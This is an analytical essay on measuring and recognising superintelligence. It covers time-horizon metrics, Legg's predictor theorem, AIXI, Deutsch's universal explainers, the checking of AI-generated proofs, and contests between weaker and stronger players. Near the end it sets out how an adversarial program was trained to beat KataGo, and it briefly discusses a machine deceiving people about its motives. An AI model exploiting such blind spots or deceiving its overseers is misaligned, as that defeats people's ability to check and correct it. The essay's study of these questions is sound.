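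In the figures Lewis used in August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and the next version, Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of 719 minutes, or about twelve hours. Developers have released stronger models since then.

Minutes have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that Opus 4.6 can handle tasks nearly two and a half times as long as Opus 4.5 can. It doesn't follow that Opus 4.6 is two and a half times as capable. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a gain of 426 minutes, more than the 293 minutes that separate Opus 4.5 from having no ability. One routine update would then have been a greater advance than the whole previous history of computing. Lewis admits that this comparison may be unfair, because the estimates are uncertain for tasks that long and the effect is smaller if the model must have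 an 80 percent chance of success. But he finds similar oddities elsewhere on the curve.

He suggests as an explanation that when a task gets slightly harder relative to someone's ability, the time it takes them multiplies. An exam question that would take Lewis weeks with the textbooks might take a doctoral student in mathematics an afternoon. METR found something similar when its own engineers did tasks drawn from maintaining METR's code about ten times as fast as the outsiders it had hired. Few people would say that the engineers were ten times as intelligent. If times multiply in this way, steady progress in ability will look like exponential growth in time horizons, and the steep curve on METR's chart and the nearly straight line on Epoch's show much the same thing.

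People use charts of AI progress to argue about how soon AI will surpass us, but we can't tell from the data which chart has the right vertical axis. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that went into it. That may be a handy rule, but it can't be true or false until someone defines equal steps of intelligence.

A model's measured time horizon can fall when its results improve. When someone edited the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at all the short tasks it had failed, its time horizon fell by about 25 percent. This happened because METR fits a single curve to all the tasks. Failures on short tasks flatten the curve, so removing them makes it steeper, and it drops below 50 percent success at a shorter task length.

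METR defines a task's length as the time people need to finish it, so it can't assign a length to a task that nobody has finished. Lewis asks how long an average physicist in 1915 would have needed to discover general relativity. Some forecasters extend the trend to horizons of between 3 and 125 years, but no engineer has ever worked for 125 years.

Lewis wonders whether money might be the least bad measure, since employers pay for labour by the hour and an AI that can do twice as much work may be worth twice as much to them. Money does have a true zero, but Brock objects that a translator doesn't become less intelligent when machine translation lowers her fees. How much a mind can earn depends partly on what other people want and what else they can buy.

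### Tests that people would fail

The LessWrong post describes a friend's proposal for recognising a superintelligence without any scale, which is to have the AI write the test. If it can produce questions that human experts can't answer even with all their existing tools, but whose answers people can easily check once they see them, then the AI is obviously ahead of us.

Readers pointed out that this test is too easy to pass. A *hash function* is a procedure that quickly scrambles a message into a short code and is practically impossible to undo. Any laptop can scramble a random message, and the world's experts will fail to find the original, though anyone could check the answer. The friend had already seen this problem in February 2026 and added a rule that the AI must be able to solve its own test without the answer key. With that rule, the test could show that an AI is ahead of every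 person in a subject, but not by how much.

The only comparisons left would be between AIs. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, presents a test of this sort that doesn't depend on human questions or answers. The test draws on the same mathematics of randomness and ideal prediction as the Legg-Hutter score. Systems have to find compact descriptions of data and predict it, and the problems get more complex without limit, so no system can reach the top of the test.

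It still has the difficulties with *K*, since nobody can be sure of having found the shortest description of anything. It also measures only one kind of ability. A machine that can compress any sequence of numbers better than we can would presumably be a good scientist, but we would have to test separately whether it could persuade a guard to open a door.

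## Whether great ability requires a complex mind

Stockfish is far simpler than a brain and still beats everyone at chess, but perhaps nothing so simple could surpass people in nearly everything. Unlike the version of the contradiction claim about simple goals, this version is supported by a mathematical theorem, though how much the theorem proves depends on what "simple" means.

### Four kinds of size

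A mind's machinery can be large or small in at least four respects:

- *Program length* is the size of the instructions it starts with.
- *Memory* is how much it can store while it works.
- *Computation* is the number of steps it takes.
- *Experience* is the amount of data it has learned from.

More computing time or memory can make up for a simpler program. A program that fits on a few pages could play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end of the game and picking the move that guarantees the best result. If there are about 4 × 10⁸⁸ lines, as Heylighen calculated, a computer that checked a billion billion of them a second would need more than 10⁶³ years to choose its first move. Someone who already had the answers could store them in a table and look up each move immediately, but the table would need more than 10⁴⁰ entries.

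The amount of computation a task needs also depends on the method. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby imagines searching for one particular atom in the visible universe, which he estimated to contain about 10⁷³ atoms. Checking them all at a million a second would take about 3 × 10⁵⁷ centuries. If the searcher could ask which half of the universe held the atom, then which half of that half, and so on, one question a second would find it in just over four minutes.

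A person starts with a genome of about three billion letters, which would fill less than a gigabyte, and grows a brain with roughly a hundred trillion connections. A machine could therefore start with simpler instructions than a human mind does and later store something more complex, or the reverse.

### The sequence that defeats a predictor

Legg's theorem in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) is about program length. He asked whether a short program could be a powerful predictor of everything.

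Legg considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some computer program could print. The complexity of a sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. A *predictor* is a program that reads the symbols so far and always produces a guess at the next one. It *learns* a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. Legg put no limit on the predictor's time, memory or data, or on how many mistakes it makes before that point.

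By the theorem, a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity *n* or less has complexity greater than *n* − *c*, where the constant *c* is the same for every *n* and every predictor.

The proof uses a sequence built to make the predictor wrong every time. Suppose the predictor always guesses that the next symbol will match the last one, and guesses 0 when there is no last symbol. Each symbol in the sequence is the opposite of the predictor's guess. It first guesses 0, so the first symbol is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second symbol is 0. The result is 101010…, a simple pattern that this predictor always gets wrong. A predictor that copies the symbol two places back can learn 101010…, but the same method produces a sequence that it always gets wrong, 11001100….

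No predictor can learn the sequence that reverses each of its guesses. A program can print that sequence by running the predictor and reversing each guess, so the sequence's complexity is at most the predictor's complexity plus a constant *c*. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity *n* or less, this sequence's complexity must be more than *n*, so the predictor's complexity must be more than *n* − *c*.

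Letting the predictor toss coins doesn't help much. The program that prints the sequence can estimate which symbol the predictor is less likely to guess and print that, so the predictor does no better than chance.

Legg also showed that the minimum is nearly achievable, because a predictor only slightly longer than *n* bits can learn every sequence of complexity *n* or less. It runs all programs up to *n* bits long side by side and copies one that has matched the data so far. But some of these programs print a few symbols and then stall forever, and no general method can tell which ones will. Legg solves this by building into the predictor the number of programs that never stall, which takes about *n* bits to write down.

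The result extends to agents that act. An agent that learns from rewards has to predict which actions will lead to reward, so Legg concluded that a very powerful one must be complex too.

It may also be impossible to prove how powerful such a predictor is. If *n* is more than about 1,000 bits, ordinary mathematics can't prove of any particular predictor that it learns every sequence up to complexity *n*. The reason is much the same as why no program can work out Kolmogorov complexity in every case. If such a proof existed, a short program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one of this kind, and print its predictor, which the theorem says has no short program. People could still build such a predictor and find by experiment that it worked well.

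### A minimum that people may far exceed

The theorem sets a minimum complexity for a given power of prediction. This rules out a simpler mind surpassing us only if our minds are close to that minimum, and there is little reason to think they are. A very short program prints the digits of pi in binary, yet most people who saw those digits without knowing what they were would never learn to predict them. Since we fail on some very simple sequences, a mind with a shorter program than ours might learn everything we can and more.

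The sequences that require a complex predictor are also very hard to compute. Legg describes one short, fixed predictor that learns every sequence whose *n*th symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, once *n* is large enough. After seeing *n* symbols, it runs every program up to *n* bits long for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, keeps those whose output matches the data, and uses the first one on its list to predict the next symbol. It can learn any sequence that a real computer could keep printing at a steady pace. The sequences it fails to learn keep exceeding the limit however far they run. At the 100th symbol the limit is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take a computer doing a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years.

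So a short program can, in principle, learn every sequence that anybody could produce in practice. Its weakness is the amount of computation it needs, since by the 100th symbol it has to run more than 10³⁰ programs for more than 10³⁰ steps each.

### Having enough responses

Ashby's *law of requisite variety* concerns regulators, which keep a system within bounds despite disturbances. Suppose the wind pushes a boat off course by anything from 4 degrees left to 4 degrees right, in whole degrees. The rudder has three settings, which turn the boat 3 degrees left, 3 degrees right, or not at all. A good helmsman can keep the boat within 1 degree of its course, so nine possible winds lead to three possible headings.

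Nobody could reduce this to two. With the rudder in any one setting, different winds always produce different headings, so each setting can bring only one wind to a particular heading. Three settings can bring at most three winds there, and nine winds therefore need at least three headings. To hold the boat exactly on course, the helmsman would need nine settings. If we measure the variety of the disturbances, responses and outcomes as logarithms of their numbers, the law is

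variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses.

Ashby compared it to the fact that you can arrange four objects in a square but not three. No invention could get round it.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies such ideas to AI agents, concludes from the law that an agent's capability depends on how many situations it can cover as well as on its computing power. This appears to support the contradiction claim, since an agent that handled every situation it could face would need an enormous range of responses.

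But having many responses doesn't require a long program. A pocket calculator that adds ten-digit numbers can give about 20 billion different answers with a tiny program. One response can also work for several disturbances. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler doesn't know which of three guests is coming to dinner. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The butler has whisky, gin and sherry, but needs only the gin and sherry to please any of the three.

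### Containing a model of the world

Choosing the right response usually takes some knowledge of how the world works. In 1970 Conant and Ashby published a theorem under the title "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", and inferred that a brain must learn by forming models of its surroundings. The title overstates the result. According to *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), the theorem covers only regulators without unnecessary complexity. The same paper gives a revised version that covers all good regulators, but allows the model to be trivial.

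In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) considered agents that can achieve many different goals, each made up of a series of steps, in a world with a finite number of states. They proved that if such an agent succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct how the world responds to actions.

Suppose a robot's actions sometimes open a door. You let it choose between two goals, one requiring the door to open at most three times in ten attempts and the other more than three times. A competent robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its choice is evidence of how often the door opens. You can estimate the probability more closely by offering the choice again with different numbers.

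If the true probability is *P*, the agent can handle goals of up to *n* steps, and its success rate falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction *δ*, then the error in the estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

For an event that happens half the time and an agent that succeeds at least 90 percent as often as the best one, the error is at most 24 percentage points when *n* is 11 and 7.5 points when *n* is 101. Planning further ahead requires a more accurate model. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not contain a model.

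Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated world with 20 states and 5 possible actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates an assumption of the theorem, but the researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model.

This supports the idea that a superintelligence would be complicated inside better than Legg's theorem does, because a superintelligence would need to plan well. It might not need a model as detailed as the world itself, since an agent that is even slightly imperfect may know nothing about some very rare events. The proof also assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its world, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to worlds that the agent sees only in part.

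### An ideal agent in one line

AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, has a very short definition. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it as a one-line equation. It works as follows:

1. AIXI considers every program that might be producing what it observes, and discards those that conflict with what it has seen.
2. It weights the remaining programs by length, much as the Legg-Hutter score does, so shorter ones count for more.
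3. It works out how much reward each possible course of action would bring under each program, and averages the results using these weights.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes what happens, and starts again.

Repeating a rule as short as "square the number and add a constant" produces the endlessly detailed pictures known as fractals. Hutter sees no reason why intelligence should need a longer description than that.

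AIXI doesn't contradict Legg's theorem, which covers only predictors that a computer could run. No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider every program. Hutter thought in 2012 that a computer could at least keep improving its guesses at AIXI's choice until they eventually settled on the right action. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), by Leike and Hutter, showed that this is possible only for a version of AIXI that may fall slightly short of the best result.

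Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a version of AIXI that a computer could run, called AIXItl. It considers only programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for *t* steps, which takes about *t* × 2ˡ steps in all. Even for *l* = 1,000, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰¹. A much rougher approximation of AIXI ran on an ordinary computer and learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and simple poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

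The definition does count against the contradiction claim, because it consistently describes an agent of the greatest possible general ability in one line. It doesn't help anyone build such an agent with a small computer.

### Short programs that produce large minds

A short program can produce a large network by training it on a great deal of text. A basic program for training a language model takes only a few hundred lines of code. Developers run far more elaborate versions on trillions of words, which can produce a network with a trillion adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. Storing those takes a terabyte or two, more than a thousand times the size of the human genome.

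Legg's theorem allows this because it measures the length of the predictor's program before the predictor sees any data. It requires a long program only where the predictor needs information that it can't learn from the sequence. Ashby noticed a similar possibility in 1956. He asked whether sociologists could ever regulate society better than human beings can, and answered that they might build a regulator, whose capacity would not be limited to theirs.

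It matters, then, whether "the mind" means the training program or the trained network. Genewein and colleagues argue that the training method should be compared with AIXI, since AIXI also starts out knowing nothing. In a conflict, though, people would face the trained network, which is hard to call simple, though it might still be simpler than a brain. A trillion parameters is about a hundredth of the number of connections in a human brain, although a living connection is much more complicated than a single number.

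A program can also make up for a lack of complexity by searching. Deep Blue beat Kasparov largely in this way, with machinery far simpler than his brain. Genewein and colleagues warn that more computation is not enough, because brute-force search alone fails in almost every domain beyond toy problems, including chess. The gains came from better ways of searching, such as quick estimates of who is winning. Stockfish now makes those estimates with a small neural network trained on a huge number of positions.

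Chess also has exact rules, which let a program work out with certainty where each move leads. Someone planning a negotiation has no such rules and must rely on a model of the other side. A simple program that searched well could not plan a negotiation until it acquired such a model, which might be very large.

### The narrow channel

Even a large model might be very unlike the models people have. In *Living Together* (2017), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that human minds are the way they are because we think so much more than we can say. He measures this gap with the *embodiment factor*, computing power divided by the rate of communication.

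Lawrence puts a brain's computing power at about 10¹⁸ operations a second, based on an estimate of what a full simulation would take. He puts the rate of human communication at about 100 bits a second. The embodiment factor, the ratio of the two, is then about 10¹⁶. A desktop computer does about 10¹⁰ operations a second and can send 10⁹ bits a second, so its factor is about 10. Lawrence compares a person to a Formula 1 car with bicycle wheels and a computer to a go-kart with sensible tyres.

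*Narratives in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a Cambridge course page that uses his idea, expresses it as the time needed to pass on one second's worth of computation. A computer would take about 20 minutes and a person about five billion years. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French journalist who was almost completely paralysed and wrote a book at two minutes a word, would have taken 15 trillion years.

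Lawrence argues that because people can't copy their thoughts into each other's heads, each of us has to keep a private model of everyone else and infer a lot from very little. He retells a scene he heard from a screenwriter. A man comes home to find his partner sitting silently on the sofa. He goes straight to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle, she bursts into tears because she realises he knows her mother has died. The scene works without dialogue because both characters and the audience have a rich idea of what the others know and feel.

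Computers share data so easily that they may not need such models. Lawrence points out that an algorithm with enough records of what people have done can predict what they will do without understanding their motives. He expected this lack of understanding to make machines fail in unfamiliar situations.

In a 2026 response, Genewein and colleagues agree that machines might never acquire the coarse abstractions that a narrow channel forces on people, or might form quite different ones. But they observe that training large models on human writing seems to produce systems that can, at least to some degree, reason with human abstractions. A language model could probably explain why the woman is crying, because it learned from the words into which millions of people had already compressed their private models.

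They are unsure whether this is enough. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, suggests that systems trained on human writing may be confined to human concepts, a limit they call the *abstraction barrier*. They doubt that a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton, however much, would arrive at general relativity. AI has since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so it can go well beyond existing human results, but it is harder to tell whether it needed new concepts. Even if the barrier is real, a large group of such machines might still be well ahead of any group of people because of their speed and memory.

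The proof by Richens and colleagues limits Lawrence's argument by showing that a machine that can pursue many long-range goals must contain a good model of its world, however quickly it can communicate. It might have no ideas we would recognise as sympathy or embarrassment, but if its world included people, it would need some way to predict them.

### The simple minds that are ruled out

A superintelligence can't be a small, simple device that foresees everything, because a mind with a short program, little memory, little computation and little experience can't be a powerful general predictor. By Legg's theorem, a mind with a short program must fail to predict some sequences, and a short program that fails only on the strangest ones needs an impossible amount of computation.

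A superintelligence could still begin as a short program and become complicated by learning. It could also have a simple goal, since an instruction to make paperclips would add very little to an already enormous program. The theorem doesn't concern feelings, so it allows for a mind with no inner experience. Lawrence thought this was the kind to worry about. His examples were the algorithms that choose people's news and adverts, which learn by large-scale trial and error what makes someone click, without any understanding of what the person would rather be doing.

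## Whether people could follow a smarter mind's reasoning

Genewein and colleagues wondered whether machines trained on human writing might never get beyond human concepts. People who fear superintelligence usually worry about the opposite, that a machine would form concepts no human could grasp. We could then never understand why its plans worked, however long we studied them. A machine limited to human concepts would be more like a person with a great deal of time and paper, and we could follow its reasoning by working through it slowly.

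### Universal explainers

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, thinks no mind could have thoughts that humans are in principle unable to understand. His argument, which he gave in a podcast interview (Patel's *David Deutsch*), has one part about hardware and another about software.

The hardware part relies on universal computation, the same idea Hassabis used when he argued with LeCun about whether brains are general. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that could carry out any computation that any other computer could, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do whatever Turing's machine does, so a person could in principle compute anything that a superintelligence computes. The person and the superintelligence would differ only in speed and memory, and Deutsch says people can add both. If somebody builds a computer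 that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking.

The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that aliens might understand something as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. They might, for example, have a special part of the brain for it. Deutsch answers that any part of a brain works by sending signals and releasing chemicals, so a computer that calculated which signals to send could do the same job. By this argument, someone born without the part that produces love could get it as an implant.

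The software part of Deutsch's case, from his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, is that people are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that can be explained. He thinks a mind either has this ability or lacks it, and compares it to number systems. Roman numerals run out of symbols when the numbers get large enough, but ten digits with place value can write every whole number, so no notation could write more of them. He expects true AI to arrive in the same way, in "a jump to universality", according to a passage in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum discussion of the book. On this view, there would be no higher level for a mind to reach after the jump.

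### Where universality begins

Patel objected that many people don't seem universal. In a survey of American adults, 21 to 24 percent were at the lowest level of literacy and couldn't find the expiry date on a driver's license or add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether they could explain quantum computing, and Deutsch said they could, apart from people with brain damage. He thinks the trouble in such a large group must lie in their software, meaning their knowledge, habits and interests, which can change. For example, some of his relatives had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

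Patel then brought up identical twins adopted by different families. Their IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, which he said is what you would expect from one person taking the test on two different days. Deutsch replied that parents might be unknowingly responding to some trait that researchers have never thought to control for. That is possible, but he has no evidence of such a trait, and it would have to make parents in different homes, often in different countries, treat the two children alike.

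Other critics ask at what IQ universality begins. If someone with an IQ of 130 could understand anything, given eternal youth and a laptop, could someone with an IQ of 100, 90 or 70? Anyone who believes in a threshold has to pick a point below which some ideas can never be understood and above which extra ability only saves time. Deutsch avoids this difficulty by putting the threshold below almost everybody. Without that assumption, it seems more natural to say that understanding comes in degrees, and then a machine could understand more than any person does.

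Turing's kind of universality has a sharp threshold, but a very low one. The Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by a few simple rules, can in principle carry out any computation if the grid is big enough, yet nobody thinks the grid understands quantum mechanics. People must have something more than universality, and Turing's result doesn't show that this extra ability is all-or-nothing.

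The comparison with number systems also suggests a doubt. A notation can write every whole number and still be unable to write a third, and someone who had only ever needed whole numbers would think it complete. If human thought had a similar gap, we might not notice it either, though that possibility isn't evidence that the gap exists.

### Computing without understanding

One participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that computing something is different from understanding it. Given an infinite notebook and infinite time, this person could probably work out A(5,5), a value of the Ackermann function. The function's rules fit on three lines, but its values grow so fast that A(4,2) already has 19,729 digits. Finishing the calculation would not help anyone understand the answer. People can also understand something about a number without computing it, as when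 you know that 2 multiplied by itself 65,536 times is even.

If a language model used a trillion parameters for each word, it would need about a trillion multiplications per word. A person doing these by hand, at one per second, would need about 32,000 years to get the first word and would still not know why the model had produced it.

Deutsch quotes a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." A second participant replies that the pencil helped because the important results went back into Einstein's head, where he could reason with them. This participant accepts that a person who added enough hardware to their brain could come to understand anything. But they argue that this future self couldn't come back and explain it to the present one, just as an adult couldn't explain to a kindergartner how group theory, a branch of algebra, relates to semiconductors.

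Someone else in the discussion argues that a limit on memory in effect limits which theories a person can entertain. Deutsch would remove that limit with better hardware, and perhaps people eventually will. But nobody can yet enlarge a person's working memory, and a machine opponent would have the better hardware from the start.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* is made up of many smaller minds that together far outperform any mind or organisation that exists now. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. Bostrom explains the last one by comparing people with other animals, whose main disadvantage is the quality of their thinking rather than its speed or their numbers.

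In a 1993 essay, Vinge asked whether running a dog's mind at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. It presumably wouldn't, which is why people suspect that a sped-up human would also miss things that a better mind would see. Deutsch would say that dogs, unlike people, aren't universal explainers, so the example isn't evidence about people. If he is right, Bostrom's quality superintelligence is only a speed superintelligence with a large memory. Bostrom thinks that any of his three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) could eventually achieve whatever the others could, since it could build them.

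But equality in the long run may help us very little in a conflict. Yudkowsky and Soares estimated that a machine might think 10,000 times faster than a person. At that speed, it would do a year's worth of human thinking in about 53 minutes. A three-second pause in a phone call would give it the equivalent of more than eight hours to plan its reply.

A machine that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person would do 240,000 hours of thinking in a day. A person working through it at normal human speed, for 2,000 hours a year, would need 120 years. By then the machine would have done another 1.2 million years of thinking. So even if Deutsch is entirely right about universality, this person could not keep up.

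The calculation assumes that you have to retrace all of the machine's thinking. Often you don't, because most of the work on a hard problem goes into ideas that fail, and you can ignore those if you only want to know whether the final answer is right.

### Checking is easier than finding

Suppose you want to find two whole numbers, both larger than 1, that multiply to 1,022,117. If you try dividing by each prime number in turn, you will fail 168 times before you get to 1,009. If a machine tells you that the numbers are 1,009 and 1,013, you can check the answer with one multiplication. You don't have to trust the machine or know how it found them.

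The difference in difficulty between finding a number's prime factors and checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. Take a 300-digit number that is the product of two 150-digit primes. Finding them by trying each prime in turn could take about 10¹⁴⁷ attempts. Checking them takes about 22,500 one-digit multiplications plus some addition, which a patient person could do with a pencil in a few days. There are much faster ways to find the factors than trying every prime, but checking them is still far easier than any known method of finding them.

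If a machine finds two numbers that multiply to the right answer, those numbers aren't noise, even if nobody can explain how the machine found them. This is an objection to the view, which some people argue for, that if a superintelligence produced something it could never explain to us, we should call it noise and not intelligence.

Formal proofs make this kind of checking possible for arguments as well as numbers. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of how intelligent or honest the author is.

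### What mathematicians made of the proofs of 2026

OpenAI's models produced a proof of the *local smoothing conjecture* on October 18, 2026, and by the next day it had been translated into Lean, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026). The conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, says roughly that waves cannot stay extremely focused for long. People had proved it only in two dimensions, and the models proved it in every dimension. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space you need to turn an infinitely thin needle around. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says it has asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

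The search for such a proof can produce far more text than the proof itself. In September OpenAI had about 10,000 AI agents work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing fluids. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that they worked for 88 hours and wrote around 130 billion tokens. Someone who read 250 tokens a minute, day and night, would need almost a thousand years to read them all. The finished paper is 166 pages long.

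Even 166 pages were hard to follow. Lean accepted the proof, and mathematicians believe it. But James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very hard "to really extract any human understanding" from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. He thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting.

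The paper may not even explain the proof that Lean checked. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code and the paper don't match. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, but in a different way from the paper. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two proofs.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, with no ordinary paper. The next day, the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematics library declared their "full confidence" in it (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann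 Hypothesis*). They had also confirmed that the code proves the actual hypothesis and not a similar statement (Techno-Science, 2026, *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*).

Alpöge chose the approach, but he wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me". He admitted that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them might make no sense. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) reports that Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, and wrote that a proof and the understanding of it are now "two quite different things".

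The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that people must be able to share a real proof, understand it and gain insight from it. Mathematicians may well want to reserve the word "proof" for that. But the Riemann hypothesis is true whatever we call the AI's code, and in a conflict with a superintelligence, whether it was right would matter more than whether its reasoning gave us insight.

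Much of the difficulty seems to come from bad writing, and none of this shows that the proofs contain ideas people can't understand. The computer scientist Henry Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes an AI-written paper in his own field that explains routine matters at length, then introduces its main idea deep in the text as if it were obvious. He could still tell which idea was the important one. Alpöge says that his code is full of garbage and that most of the argument will probably turn out to be unnecessary.

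Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and other researchers at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written a 265-page account of the ideas with the help of three AI systems, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The account still has gaps. So people seem to be catching up, as Deutsch would expect, although they are relying heavily on machines.

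They are also falling behind on the number of results. In one release in October, OpenAI published full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 percent of them have complete Lean proofs. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14. A specialist might spend weeks on one of these papers, and the models could write more meanwhile.

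### Questions that nobody can state precisely

Checking works this well only when someone can say exactly what a right answer would be. "These two numbers multiply to 1,022,117" is exact, and so is the Riemann hypothesis. Even in mathematics, a person has to confirm that the statement in the Lean file matches the intended problem. Medicine and materials science have nothing like Lean. Researchers can test a drug or an alloy by experiment, but that takes longer and covers only the questions they thought to ask.

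Plans are harder to check. Suppose a superintelligence offers a city a new design for its power grid. Engineers can check that the cables will carry the load, and they can try the design in one neighbourhood. But the city mainly wants to know whether the design will do anything it would regret, and nobody can turn that into a statement for a computer to check without first listing everything the city might regret. An 11th-century householder with a sketch of an air conditioner would have had a similar problem, because nobody then would have known to list the relevant facts.

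A correct answer can also be dangerous. If someone asks for the factors of a large number that a bank's encryption depends on, one multiplication will confirm the answer, but anyone who has the factors can read the bank's messages.

Machines may be less impressive at these vaguer problems. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis might not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so the same models could struggle to plan a wedding. But a system that struggled with that wouldn't meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, so its limits are no reassurance about a system that met the definition.

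Motives are the hardest thing to check. We can check a proof in Lean no matter who wrote it, but we can rely on a machine's account of what it wants only as far as the machine is honest. Asking for more explanation may not help, since a machine that meant to deceive us would choose the explanation most likely to work. An opponent also wouldn't normally volunteer its reasoning for us to check. We could instead watch what it does, as an employer watches a new accountant. Twenty years of accurate books are good evidence of an accountant's competence and fairly good evidence of honesty, but a thief waiting for a bigger account could produce the same record.

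## Contests between weaker and stronger players

People can also learn about a stronger mind by competing against it, and the result doesn't depend on the machine's honesty. No superintelligence exists to compete with, but chess programs have been better than the best human players for about twenty years and Go programs for about ten. Their games test the premise Yudkowsky's argument most depends on, that an agent with a large lead has no blind spot its opponent could exploit. They also show how big a head start a weaker player needs to win.

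### How a bad Go player beats a superhuman one

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. You capture a group by filling every empty point next to it.

KataGo, which the programmer David Wu released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). It combines a neural network that evaluates a position with a search that looks ahead from it. The researchers measure the search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves. They estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits.

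Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the *adversary*, only to beat KataGo. The training worked like this:

1. The adversary started with a random network, so it had no skill at Go at all.
2. It played game after game against KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Learning from both sides would have taught it to imitate KataGo.
3. When choosing a move, it ran positions through KataGo's network to see how KataGo was likely to reply. It had no access to the numbers inside the network.
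4. It first faced an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, the researchers gave it a stronger version, and later one that searched further ahead.

The first adversary won on a near technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules KataGo uses, a player gets no points for territory that still has enemy stones in it. The adversary scattered a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo, which a human would have judged to be far ahead, passed too early and lost. This worked in 99.9 percent of games, but only when KataGo played with little or no search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

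The researchers repeated the training against the repaired program, KataGo, and the new adversary found a much better trick. The adversary first lets KataGo surround a small cluster of the adversary's stones, which a good player would consider lost. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring. Over roughly the next hundred moves, the adversary slowly encloses the ring while KataGo mostly plays elsewhere. KataGo could save the ring with one simple move, but it usually doesn't, and the adversary captures the whole ring and wins.

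For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, often until one move before it loses the ring. The Go expert on the team thought that someone who had played for only a few months might have seen the danger.

The adversary used the ring trick to win 95.7 percent of 1,052 games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits a move. More search helped KataGo, but at ten million visits a move, which would take a good home computer over an hour, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. The researchers also let KataGo search a billion visits in each of five positions where it had made its losing move, and it chose a losing move every time.

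### Stronger than KataGo and weaker than a beginner

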